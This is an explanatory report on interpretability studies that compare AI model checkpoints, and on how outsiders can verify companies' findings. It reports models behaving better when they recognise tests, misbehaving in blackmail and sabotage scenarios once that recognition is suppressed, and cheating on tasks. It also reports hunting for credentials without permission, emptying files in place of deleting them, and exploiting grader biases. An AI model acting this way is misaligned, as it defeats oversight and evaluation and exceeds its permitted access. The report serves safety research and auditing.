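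The test datasets have different weaknesses. Anthropic's synthetic scenarios closely resembled ones it had used in training, so the model may just have become familiar with the type. The researchers measured only the prompts in these scenarios, so the rise cannot come from the model's own remarks that something looks fake. For the scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and financial crime, they also measured the model's replies, where a remark about being tested could activate the features. The top-ten lists also contain entries with no obvious relevance, such as colons in data files, so the researchers used judgement in choosing which features to discuss.

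#### Suppressing the features

The researchers therefore tested what the features do. They selected 14 directions, including four of the features that had grown, and pushed the model's activations the opposite way at every token. Some directions came from pairs of prompts. For example, subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario" gives a direction for fictionality.

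On 100 synthetic scenarios, the unaltered model called the situation a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Inhibiting any of the directions made it say this less often, and inhibiting some of them made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of cases. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of cases. Steering along ten random features with equal strength caused no misbehavior, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. A direction could still represent both "this is a test" and "behave well". Anthropic considers this unlikely but could not rule it out.

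Inhibition raised misconduct from zero to a few percent in the sabotage scenarios, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4, but misconduct stayed at zero in the financial-crime scenarios.

In the same experiment on an earlier checkpoint, suppressing the model's recognition of tests caused more misconduct than it did in the final model, and in some cases more than Sonnet 4 showed. If the final model behaved better only because it recognised tests more readily, the two checkpoints should have behaved alike once that recognition was suppressed. Some of the improvement therefore seems to have another cause.

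A further comparison used only the models' outputs. It exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for each possible next token:

$$\text{score}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{score}_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,\big(\text{score}_{\text{final}} - \text{score}_{\text{earlier}}\big)$$

If a token's score rose from 1 to 2, setting $\alpha = 1$ gives it a score of 3. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention tests more frequently, and often earlier in its answer. This supports the feature results without relying on a learned dictionary.

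Anthropic argues that the increased activity of the "fake" feature probably explains part of the improvement on these tests, because suppressing the feature caused misconduct. But in 1,000 responses from the earlier checkpoint, the four features predicted which would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. The system card gives no training step or date for that checkpoint, so outsiders can't tell how much training separates it from the final model.

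### Monitoring features during post-training

A later report casts doubt on this kind of inference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, compares the base model with the final one. The researchers had trouble tracing changes in behaviour to particular features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, and they found no clear relationship between the strength of that effect and how much the feature's activation had shifted. A feature whose activation grew between two checkpoints may therefore affect behaviour differently at each.

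Even at a single checkpoint, suppressing a feature and amplifying it can both reduce the same behavior. In one episode, the model searched for login credentials it lacked permission to use. Suppressing a feature for unsafe code made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, because the model stopped and refused. The researchers suggest that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness.

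When the base and final models continued the same text, directions for emotions were about equally active in both, but those for careful and methodical characters were more active in the final model. Steering an earlier version of Mythos Preview towards these characters made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. After post-training, cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions became more common, while concealment and destructive actions became slightly less common. By searching the training data for key phrases, the researchers traced some bad behaviour to examples that had rewarded something very similar.

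Anthropic also monitored features during post-training. The researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, and periodically sampled training transcripts. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation reached the top 1% of a reference set, then used Claude to sort the flagged transcripts and reviewed the most worrying ones themselves.

In one case, a fault in the training setup left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active as the model considered doing this. Rewarding this workaround might have taught the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as moral ones. The company sometimes fixed problems that the monitoring exposed, but did not train directly on the feature activations.

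Unlike a before-and-after comparison, this monitoring sampled the model repeatedly during training. But the published results are individual episodes selected because they looked troubling, and do not show how any feature developed over the training run.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic (2026) published another card that month for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, interpretability tools detected hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the risk of exploiting the grader was high. This rate across episodes does not show whether such awareness grew as training continued.

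### Detecting an injected concept

The workspace study's test for injected concepts came from an earlier Anthropic paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), which also applied the test to base models.

The researchers obtained a direction for a word such as "bread" by recording the model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. They then told the model that they might inject a thought, added the direction to its residual stream, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept. Otherwise, the injection might have made it say "bread", and it could have inferred from its own answer that a thought had been injected.

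Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The production models almost never reported an injection when there was none. Injecting the same directions before unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make "yes" answers more common, so the model was not just becoming more agreeable.

The researchers compared models by subtracting each one's false alarm rate from its rate of correct identifications. A model that names the right concept in 10% of injected trials but also reports injections in 10% of ordinary trials would score zero. None of the base models scored above zero, and they generally gave many false alarms. The researchers conclude that post-training is key to eliciting the ability.

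"Eliciting" is appropriately cautious wording, because a base model may lack the mechanism, or may have it but not answer the question as an assistant would. A document in which someone asks about injected thoughts could plausibly continue with "yes" whatever is happening inside the model.

Comparing models with the same base gives better evidence that post-training matters. Anthropic had unreleased versions of several Claude models that were post-trained differently, to minimise refusals. Some older models did better in these versions, while other such versions gave many false alarms. Each pair shared its pretraining, so these differences must come from post-training or chance. The researchers could not say whether pretraining, post-training or both explain the larger gaps between Claude generations.

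Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, again found detection strongest when the model was acting as a post-trained assistant. Their team included Anthropic researchers, so the confirmation is not fully independent. The finding may help explain why Qwen never named an injected concept in the outside tests of the workspace paper, although Qwen differs from Claude in many ways besides post-training.

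### Putting activations into words

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders have to work out what each feature means. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced a method that produces ordinary text instead (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

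The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which a single activation vector takes the place of one token, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error. With $h$ as the original activation, $\hat h$ as the reconstruction and $\bar h$ as the average activation, the researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

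$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from the overall mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would give an FVE of 0.

This objective doesn't require readable descriptions, and in some early experiments the verbalizer's text became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries Claude Opus 4.5 had written of text passages. This brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty for differing too much from the starting model helped keep the text readable.

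#### Whether the descriptions are true

A description with a high FVE can still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that FVE only compares vectors. The reconstructor could learn to recover the right activation from a false statement, as long as the verbalizer makes that statement consistently.

Quoting the input can also raise the FVE. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. A modified NLA that received the activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, but its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The study's other evaluations gave no sign that quoting was a major problem so far, but an FVE of 0.7 does not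 mean that a description captures 70% of what the model is thinking.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code between the two models by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly. They also checked the descriptions' claims about the input text against the text itself. Many were false, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during the NLA's training. General claims were more reliable than specific ones. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

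The researchers tested the descriptions causally by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit details to mouse details, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The second result is more convincing because the edit did not contain the new answer.

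#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before its release. Early checkpoints sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it, in one case suggesting that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples in the data.

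In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate analysis with sparse-autoencoder features supported this.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model was aware of being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any sampled token referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its answers. It also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

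The researchers treat that 4% as an approximate noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%. Small errors also add up over the 50 tokens checked in each response. If the method wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, and these errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 5% of responses.

The method is more convincing when used to compare conditions. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test changed the measured awareness in the expected direction. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

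Anthropic then tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was known to secretly exploit supposed scoring biases, as one of the models in the workspace study did. AI agents equipped with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's odd behaviour without seeing its training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge. An NLA trained on a later layer did not reveal the general cause, so what an audit finds can depend on the choice of layer.

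#### Using NLAs to compare checkpoints

The Opus 4.6 case studies do not follow the model through training, but a researcher could do so by applying one NLA to several post-training checkpoints. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA trained on one model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw good transfer, apparently even to the pretrained model, but did not study it carefully. The amount of text such a study could cover would be limited, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes.

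Anthropic released the training code, along with trained NLAs for popular open models, so outsiders can test the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, provides an interface to these NLAs. Training the NLA for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised its FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Outsiders cannot repeat the Opus 4.6 audit because the Claude models in the study remain private.

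### OpenAI's comparisons

Months before the Sonnet 4.5 audit, OpenAI had used a similar ranking of features to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave much more broadly. A model fine-tuned on incorrect advice, for example, may start to express malicious aims in unrelated conversations. ("Emergent" here refers to the unexpected spread of the behaviour.)

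In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on correct or incorrect advice. For each feature $i$, they computed the change in its average activation $f_i$ on the same set of prompts:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

They sorted the features by this change and used steering to test which ones affected behaviour. Several features for misaligned characters did, especially one for a "toxic persona". Pushing activations away from these features reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. So fine-tuning seems to have made the model draw more on characters it could already represent, which would explain why narrow training had such broad effects.

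The version trained on correct advice is an important control because some features change whether the advice is right or wrong. Suppose that fine-tuning on medical answers raises a medical-vocabulary feature by 0.4 in both cases, but raises a persona feature by 0.3 only when the advice is wrong. Ranking features only by how much they change after training on bad advice would put the vocabulary feature first, although it has nothing to do with the misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares models trained on bad and benign data from the same subject, so that changes common to both cancel out.

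OpenAI's researchers knew exactly what differed between their training runs, which was not possible in Anthropic's comparison of production checkpoints. But they chose the fine-tuning data to provoke the behaviour, and they compared only the start and end of fine-tuning, so their results do not show when the persona features formed in pretraining or in what order they grew during fine-tuning.

#### Training a model to have smaller circuits

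In a separate project, OpenAI changed training to make a model's circuits easier to find. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most weights forced to zero, so each component connects to few others. The researchers compared these with ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. For several simple tasks, they removed as much of each model as they could while preserving its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the models needed these parts for the tasks.

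This work shows that circuit size depends on how a model is trained as well as on the task, though it does not compare checkpoints. A circuit in an ordinary model may therefore be larger than the task requires. The researchers also trained sparse models together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between their activations and those of an existing dense model. Bridges could help researchers apply findings from the sparse model to the dense one and vice versa, but a small circuit in the sparse model does not prove that the dense model computes the answer in the same way.

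Researchers outside OpenAI have directly examined one of its sparse models, which writes computer code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested this model, with a small Pythia model as a dense control, and found that many individual nonzero weights in sparse models had an identifiable role, which was not true of the dense model.

### Google DeepMind's tools for Gemma 3

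Google DeepMind has mainly contributed tools for other researchers. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also trained transcoders, which use sparse features to imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Google DeepMind released the tools in December 2025, and visitors to Neuronpedia can explore the largest model's features in a browser (Neuronpedia, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025).

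The download page, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists tools for both the pretrained and instruction-tuned models. DeepMind made each autoencoder for an instruction-tuned model by continuing to train the one for its base model. Entries in the two autoencoders should therefore be easier to match than if each had been trained separately, although an entry's meaning may have changed during the further training. The release also includes crosscoders, but these connect different layers of one base model, not different checkpoints.

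Anyone can use these tools to compare Gemma 3 before and after instruction tuning and test the results with interventions, which the public cannot do with Claude or GPT-4o. The tools cannot show when the differences arose, because Gemma 3's intermediate checkpoints are not public.

### Few reports follow pretraining

Most of these comparisons use only a few checkpoints, usually from post-training, when developers shape the assistant they will release. Olsson and colleagues' 2022 study of induction heads is a rare company report that follows pretraining through many checkpoints. Companies have published reasonable evidence that post-training strengthens some internal representations and changes how models use them, but much less evidence about when those representations first form.

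| Subject | What the researchers compared | What they measured | Causal test | What outsiders lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early post-training checkpoint and final model | Average feature activations | Inhibited features at both stages | Weights, dictionary, step of the early checkpoint |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Base and final models, plus transcripts sampled during post-training | Features and directions for emotions and personas | Steering, on an earlier version | Weights, dictionary, full training transcripts |
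| Introspection | Base models and differently post-trained Claude models | Detection of injected concepts | Injection into activations | Weights at every stage |
| Natural language autoencoders | Single versions of Claude, with no series of checkpoints | Text descriptions of activations | Edited descriptions | Claude weights (code and NLAs for open models are public) |
| Persona features | GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning | Change in feature activations | Steering | GPT-4o weights |
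| Sparse circuits | Sparse and dense models with similar loss | Circuit size | Ablation and altered training | Less than for the others, since they can test at least one sparse model |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Tools for base and instruction-tuned models | Features at every layer | Open to any user | Gemma 3's intermediate checkpoints |

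## What kinds of access allow a company's finding to be checked

Suppose a company announces that, midway through pretraining, its newest model developed internal states that it uses as intermediate steps in answering two-step questions. The company is claiming that the model contains these states, that they affect its answers, that training produced them, and that they appeared at a particular time. An outsider needs a different kind of access to test each claim.

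### Five levels of access

| What the outsider has | A claim they can test | A claim they cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model can answer two-step questions | The model contains X |
| Activations and gradients of the finished model | X is present, and editing it changes the answers | Training produced X |
| Final weights | X is missing from the same architecture with random weights | X formed midway through pretraining |
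| Checkpoints | X was absent at one point in the run and present later | Something in the training data made X form then |
| Checkpoints, training data and code | X forms later if certain texts are removed from the data | The company's other models form X at the same stage |

The model's outputs can show that the announcement is false, but they can't confirm that it is true. If the model fails every two-step question, X cannot be helping it to answer them, but if it succeeds, it may have memorised the answers.

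A company can provide activations and gradients through its own servers without handing over the weights. Fitting a J-lens requires gradients, and the swap experiments also require permission to change the activations. Outsiders still have to trust that the servers are running the model the company described.

A researcher who has the final weights can examine any layer with any prompt. But the weights don't record when a structure formed, so a model in which it formed in the first hour of training could look the same at the end as one in which it formed in the last week.

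Checkpoints show when a structure formed, if enough of them were saved around that time. For the larger models in Anthropic's induction-head study, each snapshot was taken at twice the training step of the one before, so the last interval covered the whole second half of the run. Snapshots spaced this way can't distinguish a structure that formed 55% of the way through training from one that formed at 95%. The company also has to say what it means by "midway", because on a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 143,000, the midpoint is about step 378.

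A researcher who has the training data and code as well as the checkpoints can go back to a checkpoint from before a structure formed, change something and train again. Outsiders can do this with Olmo 3 and a few other open model families, but not with any leading commercial model.

A company might let an evaluator query 50 checkpoints without seeing their activations, or inspect every layer of one finished model but no earlier checkpoints. An outsider needs to see activations at multiple checkpoints to determine when an internal structure emerged during training.

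### Why the training record matters

Biderman and colleagues make the general case for studying training. They object to a habit they call "fix it in post", after the film-makers' phrase for leaving problems to the editing stage. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts and left the model's bias as it was. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, and they propose to measure progress by three abilities:

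| Ability | What it means | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Forecast a property of the model before training ends | Early checkpoints, or smaller models trained the same way |
| Intervene | Redirect a run that is heading somewhere undesirable | Checkpoints that can be resumed, with the data |
| Design | Construct a training procedure that reliably gives a chosen property | The whole recipe, and enough computing power to run it repeatedly |

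The last column is an inference from their argument. So far, only the loss can be predicted routinely. Prediction has partly succeeded for memorisation, where checkpoints from partway through a run were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the final model would memorise. Forecasting which passages a large model will memorise is still an open problem.

Biderman and colleagues think companies' needs have led interpretability researchers to focus on explaining why a finished model gave a particular output. They acknowledge the objection that safety teams cannot wait for a theory of training, and present their programme as an addition to quick fixes.

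Their argument is strongest for questions about origins. Someone who only wants to know whether a model recognises a test can learn a lot from the finished model. Biderman and a co-author also work at EleutherAI, which made Pythia, so they are recommending the kind of research that their own organisation's releases support. That doesn't weaken the argument much, since the claim about X is about origins.

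### Repeating a method and verifying a statement

Nanda's team and others applied Anthropic's method to Qwen, which tested the general claim that language models trained in roughly this way contain such states. This did not test Anthropic's claim that swapping an intermediate step changed 70% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers as predicted. A successful replication on Qwen would not reveal a mistake in the code Anthropic ran on Claude, and a failed one would not have shown that the Claude figure was wrong.

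Findings about when a structure forms are especially hard to transfer from open models to a company's model. Suppose a structure forms halfway through an open model's pretraining, and a company trains a similar model on ten times as much text. If the structure forms after a fixed number of tokens, it will appear 5% of the way through the company's run. If its timing depends on when the learning rate begins to fall, it may appear halfway through again. Researchers could find out which rule holds by comparing open models with different training lengths, but they would still need the company's token count or learning-rate schedule to apply it.

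Some evidence suggests that findings transfer better between large models than between small ones. Trott describes work that compared the predictions of Pythia models trained from different seeds. The predictions converged sharply early in training, then diverged, and later slowly converged again, though less so in the smaller models. Trott saw similar patterns in several behaviours and internal mechanisms. But all of these models are tiny by commercial standards, and models trained with the same recipe from different seeds have far more in common than models from two companies.

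How important it is to check a finding on the company's own model depends on what the finding is for. Induction heads are now well established scientifically because outsiders found them in models that anyone can download, even though nobody outside Anthropic has recomputed the curves for its 13-billion-parameter model. But if a company argued that a particular model was safe because its monitors could read X, evidence about Qwen would be a poor substitute for evidence about that model.

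### What the company chooses to show

An outsider with access to a model still can't see which results the company left out. Suppose the company examined ten training runs, found that a structure formed midway through three of them, and published only one of those three. An outsider with the complete record of that run could confirm every number in the paper, but would need the records of the other nine to learn how unusual the result was.

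The choice of prompts has a similar effect. If an intervention's true success rate is 50%, and a company tries five sets of 20 prompts but reports only the best set, it will typically report a rate of about 63%. There is no sign that Anthropic did this in the workspace paper, which includes unflattering results such as the 48 swaps between number words that all failed. But readers of any company report have to trust the company about how many attempts it made. An outsider who can test new prompts can correct for the choice of prompts, but not for the choice of model.

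#### OpenAI's loss figures

A release by OpenAI shows how much outsiders can check with a record that the company selected. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes this measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

Two days later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so its annual decline grew from about 2% to about 14%.

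METR could do this arithmetic without OpenAI's help, but OpenAI had chosen the measure, the models and the test text, which came from its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model's total loss on a passage is 500, its loss per token is 0.50 when the passage is cut into 1,000 tokens and 0.56 when it is cut into 900, even if the model predicts the text equally well. That difference equals more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected change of this kind would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was and so exaggerate the acceleration, but it could not produce the bend in 2026 by itself.

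The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training, which the chart omits. That plot would help assess an objection from the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the bend may reflect delayed progress more than a new and lasting pace.

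None of these people can settle the matter from the published chart. It also has only one value for each model, so readers can compare successive models but can't see how the loss fell during any single run, let alone when an internal structure formed.

Publication did prompt Anthropic to release its own figures. Mowshowitz called on the company to do so, and four days later *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave them. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that AI companies rarely share this kind of data and that the measure leaves out everything reinforcement learning adds.

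### Why companies withhold weights and checkpoints

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private. Malicious actors could use some of it, and some of it, including details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Pachocki acknowledges that even the loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

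The security argument against release is strongest for weights. Anyone who has them can fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot take them back. Checkpoints from pretraining have had no safety training. A full series of checkpoints would also help a rival work out the training schedule or resume the run from a promising point.

These are good reasons for not publishing the checkpoints of a current model. They are weaker for models that newer ones have long surpassed, and they hardly apply to measurements. A thief could not run a model from a graph of X's strength at 50 checkpoints, and a competitor would learn very little from it. Anthropic published curves of this kind for induction heads in 2022. Its researchers say they do not know when in pretraining the J-space forms, which is why there is no corresponding graph for it.

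### Code, drafts and commentaries

Companies offer several substitutes for direct access, and released code is the most useful for science because outsiders can check the method for errors and run it on open models, as dozens of tests of the J-lens show. But the code does not include the activations from Claude that produced the published numbers.

Sharing a draft early gives reviewers time to run experiments before publication. Nanda's team used that time well, but ran its replication on Qwen. Invited commentators are well placed to test whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, as Butlin and his co-authors did for the J-space's strong connections. But those who read only the paper cannot tell whether a number in it is wrong.

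Journal referees rarely see raw data either, but an editor chooses them and can reject the paper. Anthropic chose its own commentators and could have published its paper regardless of what they wrote.

### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. An evaluator could measure X at a series of checkpoints and publish only whether the company's statement was correct, which could solve the problem of X without the company releasing any weights. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators "watch models take shape in training". It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

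Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that access during training matters for safety. It argues that testing a model's final checkpoint could not have caught incidents such as the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic has given a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of several of them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own:

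| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Access or output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training checkpoints and training data |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Outputs from checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
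| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Six weeks of on-site review |

These arrangements give outsiders much more access than they had a year earlier. But none of the announced assessments is meant to check a published finding about how internal structure forms in pretraining. METR can follow a run through its checkpoints, but the run uses reinforcement learning and the stated access is mostly to behaviour. Goodfire will examine internals during training, though Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

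#### Limits on what they can publish

The rules on what outside evaluators may report matter as much as their access. A team of six from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

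This arrangement would be tolerable for a claim like the one about X. If a trusted evaluator says it checked the date and found it correct but cannot show the curve, that is some evidence for the claim, although a third party cannot repeat the check.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Critics have focused on the scope. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo Research's pilot, perhaps too far for a definite conclusion.

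Outside evaluators may also lack independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, firmly concludes that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The possibility of revocation is the most serious of these problems, because an evaluator who can lose access has a reason to be careful about embarrassing the host, even if nobody makes a threat.

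### Proving that a checkpoint came from a particular run

An evaluator who receives checkpoints still needs to know that they are genuine. A dishonest company could supply files from another run, or alter an early checkpoint to make X seem missing.

A company can publish a hash of each checkpoint when it saves the file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Publishing it prevents the company from substituting a different file later. But the hash shows only that the file existed by the date of publication, not how the company made it.

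Hengrui Jia, Nicolas Papernot and co-authors proposed a way to address this in 2021, called proof-of-learning. The developer keeps a log of checkpoints, the batches of data used between them and the training settings. A verifier takes a checkpoint $W_t$ from the log, repeats the next $k$ training steps and obtains $W'_{t+k}$. The interval passes if the result is close enough to the logged checkpoint:

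$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because, as Ai2 found when it restarted OLMo 2, training on large clusters does not repeat exactly.

The method takes far less compute than repeating the run. In a log like Pythia's, with 143 intervals of 1,000 steps, rechecking one interval takes about 0.7% of the original training compute. But a verifier who tests ten intervals at random has only a 7% chance of hitting a single forged one. The announcement about X helps because the verifier can use it to choose which intervals to test. Even so, an interval that passes shows only that the later checkpoint follows from the earlier one, which could itself be forged.

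#### How to forge a proof

Rui Zhang and co-authors showed in 2022 that an attacker can exploit the tolerance. The attacker starts with finished weights, invents a series of checkpoints that leads to them, and makes small changes to the training examples until each repeated step lands within $\delta$ of the next fake checkpoint. This can take less computation than honest training. In 2023, Congyu Fang and co-authors found more attacks and argued that nobody can yet prove such a scheme secure, because a proof would require a better theory of how gradient descent behaves.

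Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud responded the same year with a stricter version, which they called proof-of-training-data. The developer must commit to the random seed in advance, so it cannot search for convenient starting weights. A model also briefly predicts text better just after training on it, so if a logged batch shows no such improvement, the verifier can infer that the developer probably did not use it. These checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time, but they can still miss a small amount of undeclared data.

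All of these checks require the verifier to hold the checkpoints, data and code, which companies withhold. An evaluator inside the company could run them. Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory remove the need for access, because they let a developer prove that it performed a calculation without revealing the inputs, but they are still very slow. In a scheme that Kasra Abbaszadeh and co-authors published in 2024, proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a run of 143,000 steps would take about four years, even though the network is smaller than any model in the Pythia family.

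A valid proof would establish only that the checkpoints are real. To check the interpretation, someone would still have to look for X in them.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

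The Act's list does not mention activations or intermediate checkpoints. The wording looks broad enough to cover them, but no published case has tested it. The Commission may use the power only to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A scientific claim about X would fall outside those purposes unless the company relied on it to argue that a model was safe.

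The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it as a way to demonstrate compliance, but Meta declined. Signatories must arrange independent outside evaluations of models that may pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. Evaluators must have adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and relevant training data if the evaluation requires them. After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

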